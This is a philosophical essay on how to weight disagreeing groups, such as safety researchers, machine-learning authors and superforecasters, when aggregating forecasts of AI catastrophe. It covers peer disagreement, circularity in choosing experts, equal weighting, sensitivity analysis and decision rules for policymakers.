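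The second premise is true of every forecast, so it can't be what makes AI special. We trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow because of her record on past days. We haven't observed her accuracy for tomorrow, but we have no reason to think tomorrow will be a different kind of day. The argument about AI therefore depends on some people disputing that past forecasting questions resemble the question of AI catastrophe.

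But if any dispute about resemblance were enough to disqualify a criterion, no subject would have one. *The epistemology of moral disagreement* (Cosker-Rowland 2017) makes this point with an example from Jason Decker and Daniel Groll. Biologists and young-earth creationists disagree about both the age of the earth and who the experts on it are, since the creationists defer to their pastors. The fossil record can't settle the matter between them, because some pastors hold that God planted misleading fossils. If justified belief required an independent check on the experts that both sides accepted, nobody, including biologists, would know that the earth is millions of years old.

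That conclusion is absurd, so the lack of a neutral test doesn't show that both sides are equally justified. A concerned researcher or a skeptic may be in the biologist's position, and may know it. But an aggregator can't produce an estimate that both camps will accept by announcing which camp is in that position.

The argument shows that no criterion can be neutral among all possible views, because someone could always hold a view on which that criterion is worthless. Two particular groups might still share a criterion, depending on how much else they agree about.

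### Ann and Beth

In Elga's example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion and agree on very little that bears on it. Elga asks whether Ann, setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, would think Beth just as likely as herself to be right about it. If they had disagreed about 5,243,324 × 922, Ann could easily answer the same question from Beth's training and record at arithmetic, without needing an opinion about the product.

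Ann has no such separate basis for judging Beth on abortion. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of this. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still holds these opinions, and they give her grounds to expect that Beth will be wrong about abortion too. So she doesn't count Beth as a peer and needn't give Beth's view equal weight.

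If Ann thinks Beth is wrong often enough, Elga adds, Beth's disagreement should make her more confident. Suppose Ann is 60% sure of her view and expects Beth to be right only 40% of the time on yes-or-no questions of this kind. When Beth disagrees, Ann's confidence should become

(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 69%.

If Beth reasoned the same way about Ann, she would also go from 60% to 69%, in the opposite direction. A linear pool never gives this result.

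Elga considers the objection that Ann isn't entitled to her low opinion of Beth, because it assumes that Ann's own views about souls, infants and rights are correct, and Beth disputes those too. According to the objection, Ann should treat all the disputed questions as one, set aside her reasoning about them, and then ask how reliable Beth is. She would then have no reason to think Beth less reliable than herself, so she would have to count Beth as a peer and suspend judgment.

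He replies that once Ann has set so much aside, she has no definite opinion of Beth left. You can say what you would think of Jennifer Lopez if you ignored everything you had read in the tabloids, because the tabloids affect your opinion of her fairly separately from your other beliefs. But you can't say what you would think of her if you ignored the fact that the earth exists, because too much of your thinking depends on that fact and there is no single way to remove it and leave the rest intact. Ann's views on the abortion cluster are a large and central part of her moral and political outlook, so setting them aside is more like ignoring the earth's existence than ignoring the tabloids.

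Ann could still think well of Beth's mathematics, manners and taste in films. But to judge from these how reliable Beth is on abortion, she would need to know which of them go with good moral judgment, and her opinion about that is part of the outlook she has set aside. The same reasoning underlies the third and fourth premises of the general argument, which concern forecasting contests.

Elga limits the reply to disagreements as deep as this one. If Ann and Beth agreed about most of politics and differed only on abortion and a few closely related questions, Ann might well consider Beth a peer, or nearly one, and would then have to give her opinion a lot of weight. He thinks such cases are a small share of the disputes people care about.

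Cosker-Rowland thinks people who disagree about one moral question often agree about many others. People who disagree about abortion, for example, usually agree that slavery is wrong and that nobody may torture the innocent for fun, and people who disagree about the moral status of animals often agree about nearly everything else. Cosker-Rowland thinks this agreement is enough for them to treat each other as approximate peers. The philosopher Katia Vavova makes an exception for disagreements that come down to basic principles, because she thinks neither person then has any positive reason to think the other reliable. Cosker-Rowland answers that respect for someone's judgment on many other moral matters is such a reason.

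### How deep the dispute over AI goes

The two camps agree on much. In the 2023 project, both expected similarly capable AI by 2100, and the tournament's two groups agreed about natural causes of extinction. Both accept the rules of probability, the published test scores of current systems and, for the most part, the same account of how developers train those systems.

They still disagree about how fast AI will progress, what goals AI systems will acquire, how hard it would be to kill everyone, how society will respond, and how far to trust theoretical arguments.

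By Cosker-Rowland's standard, that is probably enough agreement for the camps to treat each other as approximate peers. It is harder to say on Elga's account. Suppose a concerned researcher sets aside all her beliefs about the goals of AI systems and society's response. Unlike Ann, she still has a definite opinion of the superforecasters. She knows they are careful, honest and good at predicting elections. But with her views about AI set aside, she can't say how much skill at predicting elections helps with predictions about AI.

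The camps differ on few questions, but one of those questions determines how much a good track record should count. Their shared background gives each camp a reason not to dismiss the other, and a weight of 0 or 1 for either would be hard to defend. But it doesn't settle whether an aggregator should give the AI experts a weight of 0.3 or 0.7, and that choice moves the estimated probability of catastrophe by 2100 from 5.1% to 9.0%.

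When no definite opinion remains, Elga's rule doesn't settle the matter, so Ann can keep the belief she already has. An aggregator who belongs to neither camp may have no belief to keep, but still has to choose the weights.

### Cognitive islands

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen defines a *cognitive island* as a subject in which only experts can tell who the experts are. Such a subject is *subtle*, meaning that ordinary adults cannot test for expertise in it, and *isolated*, meaning that it has no links to a subject where they can.

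Axe-throwing isn't subtle, because anyone can see whether the axe hits the target. Aeronautical engineering isn't either, because anyone can see that planes rarely crash, even though few of us could judge the engineers' calculations. Particle physics probably is subtle, but it isn't isolated, because nuclear engineers depend on its results and anyone can see that reactors run and bombs explode. Nguyen takes this method of checking one subject through another from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who calls it *indirect calibration*. Nguyen thinks the most likely islands are morality and the arts, where outsiders can't recognize good work and no testable subject depends on the experts' verdicts.

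Some philosophers have concluded that expert advice is useless in fields where it takes expertise to recognize an expert. Michael Cholbi argues that anyone who could recognize a moral expert must already be one, and so doesn't need the advice. Nguyen replies that most people who want advice are neither complete novices nor perfect experts. He imagines a friend who always reaches the same moral conclusions as he does, but in moments rather than a month. If he has to decide today whether to report a student for plagiarism, he has good reason to do as she says. He also imagines an adviser whose arguments regularly persuade him, on reflection, that his own were worse. This gives him reason to think the adviser knows more than he does, even though he relied on his own judgment to recognize it.

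A skeptic could come to respect a concerned researcher in this way, or the other way round, but this doesn't seem to have happened much in the 2023 project.

Reasons of this kind are also private, because someone with different judgment might find the adviser's arguments weak. Nguyen calls an uncontroversial, generally accepted way of evaluating experts a *public license*, and follows the philosopher Sarah McGrath in thinking that morality can't have one. No test shows who has good moral judgment the way an eye exam shows who has good vision. Nguyen thinks no cognitive island can have a public license, because people with different views will pick different experts or rank the same experts differently. Libertarians and progressives may agree on who counts as an economist and still disagree about which economists to trust. An individual can decide what to believe about AI without a public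 license, but an aggregator who wants both camps to accept the weights needs one.

### Whether AI catastrophe is an island

Nguyen doesn't discuss AI, but forecasting AI catastrophe currently seems subtle in his sense, because an ordinary person can't check in time who is good at it.

It is less clear whether the subject is isolated, because it has strong links to machine learning, and anyone can see that machine learning works. An ordinary user can tell, for example, that a chatbot writes passable letters. That is a good reason to trust its engineers about how to build chatbots. It might also seem to be a reason to trust them, or the safety researchers who study the same systems, about the danger of AI catastrophe.

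Indirect calibration works only when the success we observe depends on the theory we want to check. Working reactors are evidence for particle physics because engineers use the physics to build them, and the reactors wouldn't work if it were badly wrong. Machine-learning engineers don't use anybody's probability of extinction to build a chatbot, and its output would be the same whether the true risk was 0.01% or 50%. Forecasts of catastrophe rely on machine learning, but machine learning doesn't rely on the forecasts, so its success isn't evidence that they are accurate.

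Some parts of the subject do produce results that outsiders can check. Safety researchers helped devise the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and its success is some evidence that those researchers understand current systems. The camps disagree about whether the technique will still work on systems more capable than the people rating them. An insurer could provide another test by using concerned researchers' estimates to set premiums for AI accidents. If it stayed solvent without losing its customers to cheaper rivals, outsiders would have a reason to trust those estimates, at least for accidents short of human extinction.

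Nguyen allows for intermediate cases. Elijah Millgram, whose work he draws on, suggests that high finance before the mortgage crash was very hard for outsiders to check. Nguyen suggests calling such a subject a cognitive swamp, because it has tests and links, but they are so obscure that for a time it works much like an island. AI catastrophe seems closer to a swamp. Every year researchers can run more tests of whether AI systems deceive their supervisors or how they behave when someone tries to shut them down, and both camps can read the results. But drawing conclusions about extinction from those results still depends on the questions on which the camps disagree.

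### Runaway echo chambers

On a cognitive island, people who start with a mistaken view tend to pick bad advisers, who then confirm the mistake. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*. It forms when people use their own beliefs to choose the experts they check those beliefs against, and have no independent way to detect errors. It doesn't require laziness, dishonesty, or the deliberate isolation found in some political media. The usual advice to check your opinions against those of people you respect makes the problem worse.

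The effect can be large. Suppose someone is 60% sure that the risk from AI is high. She looks for a sensible adviser, which to her means one who shares her view, and he tells her that the risk is high. She treats him as an independent witness who is right 70% of the time, so her confidence rises to 78%. A second and third adviser chosen the same way raise it to 89% and then 95%. Someone who starts at 40% and chooses advisers who think the risk is low falls to 22%, 11% and then 5%. Even if the advisers are excellent judges, the first person should have stayed at 60%, because she chose advisers who would agree with her whether or not the risk was high.

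The two aggregators who repeatedly pooled the same verdicts counted old evidence more than once. Here the error is harder to notice because each adviser is a new person who may have new arguments.

One remedy is to stop filtering and let everybody influence you. Nguyen reports that Bert Baumgaertner tested this in computer models and found that listening to everyone led people toward the truth only if the more confident speakers were also more likely to be right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs people held most stubbornly. Giving equal weight to everyone who offers an opinion on AI avoids choosing advisers by whether they agree with you, but the result depends on who felt strongly enough to speak.

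### The wheel

This difficulty has a more general form, known in philosophy as the problem of the criterion. Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, takes it from Montaigne. To know which appearances are true, we need a method of telling true ones from false ones. To know whether the method works, we have to check that it picks out the true ones, which we can't do unless we already know which they are. Montaigne called this being on the wheel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces the puzzle back to Sextus Empiricus, who presented it as an issue between ancient skeptics and Stoics.

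Chisholm sees three ways to respond. A *methodist* starts with a criterion and accepts whatever it yields. A *particularist* starts with some things we plainly know, such as that this is a hand, and judges criteria by whether they fit those things. A philosophical skeptic says that we can't start in either place and so can't know anything. Chisholm was a particularist, but he admitted that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question."

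The dispute over AI has its own methodists and particularists. An aggregator who weights people by their forecasting record and publishes whatever number comes out is a methodist. Chisholm's complaint that methodists begin with a sweeping generalization and can't say why they chose it over another isn't quite fair here, because people have checked forecasting records against outcomes many times. They generalized from known cases, as a particularist would. The problem arises when they extend the generalization to a question with no known cases.

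Someone who says a method must be faulty because it gives AI catastrophe a 12% chance, or because it gives only 2%, is a particularist. Everyone reasons this way at times. For example, both camps can reject a rule that always predicts no change, because it gives extinction a probability of zero and both are sure that is wrong. But the judgment that 12% or 2% is wrong is less certain than the judgment that one has a hand, a standard example in arguments for particularism.

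According to the encyclopedia, other philosophers start with all their judgments about cases and methods, then revise the ones that fit badly until the whole set makes the most sense. The concerned camp and the skeptics could each do this carefully and end up with different coherent sets of opinions, each with its own list of reliable forecasters.

Chisholm borrows a comparison from Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. A traveler may follow the wrong road for a long time without suspecting it, but when it ends in a coal pit he needs little judgment to see his mistake. Bad methods usually fail this visibly sooner or later, and people learn from it. But a method that underestimates the risk of AI catastrophe might not be found out until the catastrophe, and one that overestimates it may look sensible for decades.

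### Circularity that nobody can avoid

If every attempt to justify a method begs the question, it may seem unfair to criticize aggregators for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* defines an epistemically circular argument as one that defends a source of belief with premises that come from that source. We can't show that eyesight is reliable without looking at things, or that memory is reliable without remembering how well it has worked. William Alston, who first used the term in this sense, argued that the same holds for all our basic sources of belief.

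Philosophers disagree about how bad this circularity is. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, described his results as mostly optimistic. According to *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016), he held that a circular argument can justify a belief, but that it can't give our belief in a basic source a certain desirable status. Bondy thinks that Alston's defense of such arguments faces serious difficulties, and Lammenranta, in *Circularity and Stability*, argues that Alston's appeal to practical rationality, meant to avoid presupposing that our sources are reliable, fails. *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge* (2019) argues that knowing things by perception and knowing that perception is reliable depend on each other at the same moment, that neither has to come first, and that this dependence isn't vicious.

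Even on the most tolerant of these views, an aggregator who uses a view about AI risk to weight people is doing something worse than a person who trusts her eyes. The person has no general substitute for eyesight and memory, while the aggregator could, for example, report two estimates or none. Trusting eyesight also favors neither camp, since concerned researchers and skeptics both do it, whereas weights that presuppose a high risk favor the people who believe in one. And eyesight can provide evidence of its own errors, as when a stick looks bent in water and straight out of it. But if an aggregator gives weight only to people who share a certain view of the risk, their agreement can't reveal that the view is mistaken.

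Barnett suggests that the real fault is relying on a questionable source about anything, not the circular reasoning. He discusses Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is reliable, though she has no reason to believe so and no other way to tell how much fuel she has. In the usual version, she concludes by bootstrapping that the gauge works. Barnett thinks she went wrong earlier, when she relied on the gauge to tell her how much fuel she had. On his diagnosis, the aggregator's mistake is to rely on a disputed opinion about AI without independent support, even if the weights are for some other question.

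### Criteria both camps accept in advance

An aggregator may not need a criterion that is neutral among all possible views. To settle a dispute between two groups, it could be enough to find one that both accept before they see whom it favors. Two teams can likewise agree on a referee before a match, even if that referee wouldn't satisfy someone who rejects the rules of the game.

A criterion that both camps in the AI dispute accept in advance can still be wrong. Two astrologers could agree to let the one who knew more about the planets settle their argument, and the two camps could likewise share a mistaken idea of what makes a good forecaster. But an aggregator who used their agreed criterion wouldn't have favored either camp by choosing it.

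Accepting the criterion in advance also guards against errors that people can't see in themselves. Betts (2023) argues in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment* that unconscious biases distort our estimates of our own and other people's abilities. He concludes that even if two people are peers, neither should be confident of having recognized it in a dispute about beliefs they cherish. If that is right, camps that had agreed to go by track records could still misjudge the records of people they disliked. They would do better to agree on the scoring formula too, and let someone apply it without knowing the forecasters' names.

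Some view-neutral criteria exist. Both camps would accept that a forecaster should get simple arithmetic right, shouldn't call extinction more likely than catastrophe, and should know roughly how developers train current systems. They would probably also accept that someone with a long and good forecasting record should count for more than someone who has never made a forecast.

These tests separate some groups, such as the tournament's participants and the general public. But they hardly separate the two camps, which scored nearly the same on machine learning in Field's survey and on accuracy in the tournament. Few people in either camp would fail a coherence check.

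The effect on the estimate is correspondingly small. Suppose a coherence test removed three of the 30 AI experts and four of the 88 superforecasters without changing either group's median probability of catastrophe by 2100. If the aggregator weighted each group by its size, the estimate would fall from 4.6% to 4.5%.

Most tests that both camps would accept don't separate them, partly because of who takes part. Someone who can't do arithmetic doesn't usually become a superforecaster or publish on machine learning, so both camps have already passed most of these tests by the time they meet. Harder tests might separate them, and the general argument doesn't rule out a test that both camps accept and one then fails.

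The losing camp might say at that point that it no longer trusts the test. Some loss of trust is reasonable, because a surprising result is evidence that a test is faulty. Suppose a skeptic was 80% sure that a test was sound, and expected the concerned camp to win it easily with probability 10% if it was sound and 30% if it wasn't. After the concerned camp wins, the skeptic should still be

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 57%

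sure that the test is sound. A skeptic who drops the test altogether has gone further than the surprise justifies.

A test whose result the camps can't guess is harder to find. The tournament's scores are public, so a concerned researcher who proposes judging people by AI questions, or a skeptic who proposes climate questions, already knows roughly who will do best. Only questions about future events would let the camps choose a test before knowing whom it favors.

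The aggregator must also decide whose agreement a criterion needs. A test that the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts both accept may not be acceptable to both LeCun and Yampolskiy, who are much further apart. Each additional party can reject some criteria, and Christensen's man in the foil hat would reject nearly all of them. The tournament's two camps would presumably agree to leave him out, but they might disagree about an AI researcher who thinks extinction is certain or an economist who thinks the whole question is silly. Deciding whether to include those people is again a choice about whose probabilities count.

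## Reporting an estimate when the weights are disputed

An aggregator who can't find a criterion that both camps accept still has to report something. Suppose that safety researchers put the probability of AI catastrophe at 20%, published machine-learning researchers put it at 5%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. These numbers are made up, but each is close to a real survey or tournament result.

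### Equal weights

The obvious way to avoid favoring anyone is to give each group the same weight. The average of 20%, 5% and 1% is 8.7%.

Another aggregator might use two groups, people who work on AI safety and people who don't. She would average the machine-learning authors and the superforecasters to get 3%, then average that with the safety group's 20% to get 11.5%. A third might put everyone who works on AI into one group at 12.5% and end up with 6.8%. All three aggregators weighted their groups equally, and each grouping reflects a real similarity between people.

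| How the aggregator groups people | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Three groups | 8.7% |
| Machine-learning authors and superforecasters together | 11.5% |
| Safety researchers and machine-learning authors together | 6.8% |
| Every person equal: 20 safety researchers, 400 authors, 80 superforecasters | 5.0% |
| Every person equal: 200 safety researchers, 200 authors, 100 superforecasters | 10.2% |

Splitting a group changes the estimate too. If the aggregator starts with three groups and divides the safety researchers into technical and policy specialists, both at 20%, the average rises from 8.7% to 11.5%, though no expert has changed their estimate. With enough splitting, an aggregator could bring the average as close as they liked to any figure between 1% and 20%, and still say truthfully that every group had equal weight.

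Weighting every respondent equally avoids the need for groups, but the estimate then depends on the sample sizes, as the last two rows show. There are far more machine-learning authors than safety researchers, so a survey of everyone in both fields would give a figure close to 5%. A skeptic may think the larger field should count for more. A concerned researcher may answer that the size of a profession depends on how many people companies want to hire, which is little evidence of who understands the danger.

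Equal weights prevent an aggregator from excluding a group, and more elaborate weights may not be much better. In the studies by Cooke and colleagues, weighting experts by performance reduced the typical error by only about 12%. Equal weighting is easiest to defend when someone else has drawn the groups, as in the 2022 tournament, because the aggregator cannot choose a convenient division.

An aggregator could also try to group people by where their opinions come from, so that a group who have read the same authors and argued with each other counts as one person. This would stop a large circle of like-minded people from outvoting everyone else. But a skeptic would probably call the safety researchers one such circle, and a concerned researcher would say the same of the superforecasters.

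### Fixing the rules before seeing the forecasts

Many medical journals require researchers to register their trial analysis plans before they have any results, because someone who chooses the analysis afterward can often find one that gives the answer they wanted. An aggregator could likewise publish its definition of an expert, groups, weights and formula before collecting any forecasts. Without such a plan, the aggregator in the example could pick any estimate in the table.

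If Rodriguez had fixed her weights before seeing the tournament's results, she could not have changed her estimate by later deciding to trust the AI experts more. With a weight of 0.7 for the superforecasters and 0.3 for the experts, for example, her estimate for catastrophe by 2100 would have been 5.1%.

Registration stops people from tuning the weights to the result, but it doesn't remove the opinion that shaped the rule. An aggregator who already worries about AI will probably count years of work on AI safety as an important qualification and give safety researchers a group of their own. She also knows roughly what they will say, because earlier surveys are public. If she gives them a third of the weight and they answer 20%, as she expected, they add 6.7 percentage points to the estimate, which she could have predicted when she wrote the rule.

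A registered rule can also turn out to be bad. For example, half of the machine-learning authors might misread the question and give the risk over the next million years. The aggregator can then publish the results under both the original and corrected rules, so that readers can see how much difference the change made.

### Choosing people without knowing their views

The aggregator can also hide the candidates' views on AI risk from the people who select the experts, for example by having an assistant delete those views from the candidates' CVs. Or it could draw names at random from everyone who meets a published standard. Either method prevents the selectors from rejecting a qualified person because they disagree with that person's estimate, which is the simplest form of the circularity.

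Candidates' views are hard to hide completely. A selector who sees three papers on preventing human extinction on a CV can roughly guess what the candidate thinks, but deleting the papers would also delete the evidence of expertise. If the standard requires publications on AI risk, the panel will probably lean toward concern even if the selectors don't know any candidate's views.

The way an organizer finds people can have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that recruited forecasters mainly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter from AI Digest, which publishes material on AI progress. The forecasters tended to be junior, to expect advanced AI fairly soon and to estimate a high risk of AI catastrophe. Recruiting this way could produce such a sample even if the organizers never looked at anyone's opinions. Experts' own views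 may also affect whether they reply, and most of the researchers AI Impacts invites to its surveys don't respond.

A small panel can be lopsided by chance. If 30% of qualified people are concerned and the aggregator draws ten at random, the panel has a 15% chance of including at most one concerned person. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this in its 2023 project by choosing 11 people from each camp. That is a good way to find out why people disagree, but the panel's average estimate mostly reflects how the organizer divided the seats.

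### Reporting each group separately

The aggregator could publish the estimates of 20%, 5% and 1% side by side without combining them. This requires no weights between the groups, and a reader who trusts one group more can use its figure. But the reader can then use the same circular reasoning, by deciding whom to trust based on which estimate they like.

Reporting a separate estimate for each group of experts shows their disagreement only if opinions differ between the groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the first surveys of a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up to track experts' predictions. The forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy differed only slightly, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. Yet disagreement between individual experts accounted for 51%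 of the total variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

Reporting only a median for each of the four professions would have hidden nearly all of this disagreement. For example, a quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with recent AI methods to generate most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. An aggregator who reports groups separately should therefore also report the spread of opinion within each group.

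Another approach is to give a separate estimate for each possible answer to a related question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of the panel, which used the tournament's definition of catastrophe. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030.

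Readers can combine these two numbers with their own views about progress, so the aggregator doesn't have to decide who is right about it. But this only deals with disagreement about progress, which wasn't the main thing the two camps in the 2023 project disagreed about.

### Showing how the estimate depends on the weights

In a *sensitivity analysis*, the aggregator varies the weights and reports what happens to the estimate. If the safety researchers have weight a, the machine-learning authors b and the superforecasters c, the estimate in percent is

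p = 20a + 5b + c.

Suppose a policymaker wants to know whether the risk is above 5%. Because the weights add up to 1, we can write

p − 5 = 15a − 4c.

The risk is therefore above 5% whenever the safety researchers' weight is more than 4/15 (about 27%) of the superforecasters' weight. Someone who trusts the superforecasters three times as much as the safety researchers would still put the risk above 5%. The machine-learning authors' weight doesn't affect whether the risk is above 5%, because their estimate is exactly 5%, so this policymaker can ignore any argument about how much they know about the danger.

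The aggregator can also report a range. If both camps agree that each group should get at least a fifth of the weight, the estimate must lie between 5.6% and 13.2%. Without that agreement, it can be anywhere from 1% to 20%. Some philosophers and statisticians recommend using a set of probabilities like this instead of a single number when the evidence doesn't support a precise one.

A range shows the disagreement, but someone has to choose its limits. If the aggregator includes LeCun at 0% and Yampolskiy at 100%, the range covers every possible answer. More evidence can't narrow it, because Bayes' rule never changes a credence of exactly 0 or 1. To get a useful range, the aggregator must leave out the most extreme people or adjust their figures, and explain why. The true risk could also lie outside this narrower range, as Karger warned about the tournament's estimates.

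The answer format is worth varying as well as the weights. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results pointed out that when members of the public gave the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a tenfold effect on the superforecasters would lower the bottom of the range from 1% to 0.1%.

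The estimate also depends on who is chosen to represent a skill. Another commenter noted that several forecasters with especially strong recent results, including a team called Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, though the commenter admitted that the sample was tiny. If the aggregator in our example replaced the superforecasters with accurate forecasters who said 5%, the average of the three groups would rise from 8.7% to 10%.

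### When every weighting supports the same action

A decision-maker may not need to settle the weights. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on measures that would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by one hundredth of its current level. Such a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. If the superforecasters are right and the risk is 1%, the measures would save an average of

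0.01 × 0.01 × 800 million = 80,000 lives,

or one life for every $125,000. If the safety researchers are right and the risk is 20%, they would save 1.6 million lives, at about $6,000 each. American regulators generally value a life at around $10 million, so the government should spend the money in either case.

The government should also spend the money for any risk between 1% and 20%, because the number of lives saved rises in proportion to the risk. It therefore only has to check the lowest and highest estimates, and can ignore the dispute about weights.

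The camps might still disagree about whether the measures would work. With the risk at 1%, the spending would be worthwhile only if the measures reduced the risk by at least about one part in 8,000. A skeptic who thinks that nobody knows how to make future AI systems safer could believe the reduction would be smaller than that. The government should therefore do the calculation with each camp's views on the measures as well as its estimate of the risk.

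People who disagree about extinction may also agree about smaller disasters. In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Even at 35%, cheap precautions against such events would probably be worthwhile.

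Something similar may be true of extinction. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Rodriguez thought the later dates the skeptics gave for harm in the 2023 project pointed toward many of the same precautions, perhaps with less urgency. Karger suggested that people who disagree about the size of the risk might agree on policies. An aggregator could find out by asking forecasters which actions they support as well as how large they think the risk is.

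### When the weights change the decision

Now suppose the government is considering a long pause in the development of advanced AI. It thinks the pause would certainly prevent a catastrophe but would do 6% as much harm as the catastrophe. The pause is worthwhile if the risk is above 6%. The government should pause if it gives the three groups equal weight, which puts the risk at 8.7%, but not if it gives each expert equal weight, which puts the risk at 5.0%.

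Some decision rules don't require weights. One is to choose the action you would regret least in the worst case. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, the pause counts as a loss of 6. If the risk is 1%, pausing loses 6 to avoid an expected loss of 1, so it is worse than not pausing by 5. If the risk is 20%, not pausing avoids the loss of 6 but has an expected loss of 20, so it is worse than pausing by 14. Under this rule, you would pause, because 5 is less than 14.

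This rule depends only on the lowest and highest estimates. If the highest group had said 10% instead of 20%, failing to pause would be worse by only 4, and following the rule would mean not pausing. Whoever decides which groups to include can therefore still decide the outcome.

The government could instead make a commitment that takes effect only if a particular warning sign appears. The skeptics in the 2023 project saw about a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger, such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would also become more worried.

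Both camps could therefore agree now to restrictions that begin if an evaluator reports this finding. The skeptics would expect to give up very little, because they think the restrictions will almost certainly never apply. But the agreement could include only restrictions that are worthwhile at a risk of 1%, which rules out the pause. A concerned researcher could also object that a dangerous system might appear without this warning.

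An official who has to decide about the pause itself has to choose weights and should say so. For example, a minister could say, "I gave the safety researchers half the weight, because ignoring them seemed the worse mistake." Voters could then argue with that judgment, which they couldn't see if the minister said only that experts put the risk at 11.5%.

### How three projects choose experts and present disagreement

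The Forecasting Research Institute selected experts for its 2022 tournament from people who had expressed interest. For its panel, Murphy and colleagues instead looked for prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. The 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy specialists.

Weighting experts by prominence is useful for finding out what influential people think, and a person can apply it without a view on how dangerous AI is. But those people may be wrong about catastrophe, and their prominence depends partly on whom governments and journalists already listen to.

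The panel's median expert gave a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 even assuming rapid progress, while the tournament's AI experts gave 12% without that assumption. The different selection rules may explain part of the gap, but the surveys were also nearly four years apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute publishes separate medians for experts, superforecasters and the general public, so readers can see when each group's view changes. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap roughly in half. Since the same people answered both times, changes in who replied can't explain the narrower gap.

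AI Impacts uses a simpler rule for its survey, inviting researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. Anyone can check whether it followed the rule, and the organizers' opinions about AI risk don't affect who gets an invitation. But a reader who takes the survey's median as the experts' estimate gives all the weight to these researchers and none to superforecasters.

The median also hides much of the disagreement among those authors. AI Impacts also publishes the mean, which was more than three times the median in the 2023 survey because some respondents gave very high figures. AI Impacts asked about extinction in three ways to see how much the wording mattered.

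The International AI Safety Report relies on governments to choose some of its experts. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set the rules for the first edition. Countries that had attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit, along with the United Nations, nominated an advisory panel. The chair appointed the writers and had the final say on the text. The rules required a breadth of views and an explanation of where and why experts disagree. Panel members who still objected to the near-final draft could have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

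The chair is Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun but, unlike him, has publicly warned about AI catastrophe. A skeptic might therefore worry about his power to choose the writers. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list more than 100 contributors. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are worried about extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI is a normal technology. Government nominations also limit the chair's influence, though a government may choose someone for seniority or loyalty as well as for knowledge of AI.

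Bengio and colleagues give separate median estimates of the chance that AI will speed up its own development so much that six years of progress take two, with 20% for AI forecasting experts and 8% for superforecasters. They present disagreement about AI capabilities in 2030 as four scenarios, from stalled to accelerating progress, and call all of them plausible without saying how likely each is.

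They give no probability for a loss of control over AI, which could have outcomes as severe as human extinction. They write that some experts find it implausible and others find it likely enough to deserve attention, and they attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them.

This avoids any dispute over weights and tells readers what the argument is about. But "plausible" could describe a probability of 2% or 60%, so a policymaker can't tell whether the risk is above a threshold like 5%. Readers also can't tell how many experts hold each view, so they may assume that the two sides are about the same size and give each side half the weight.
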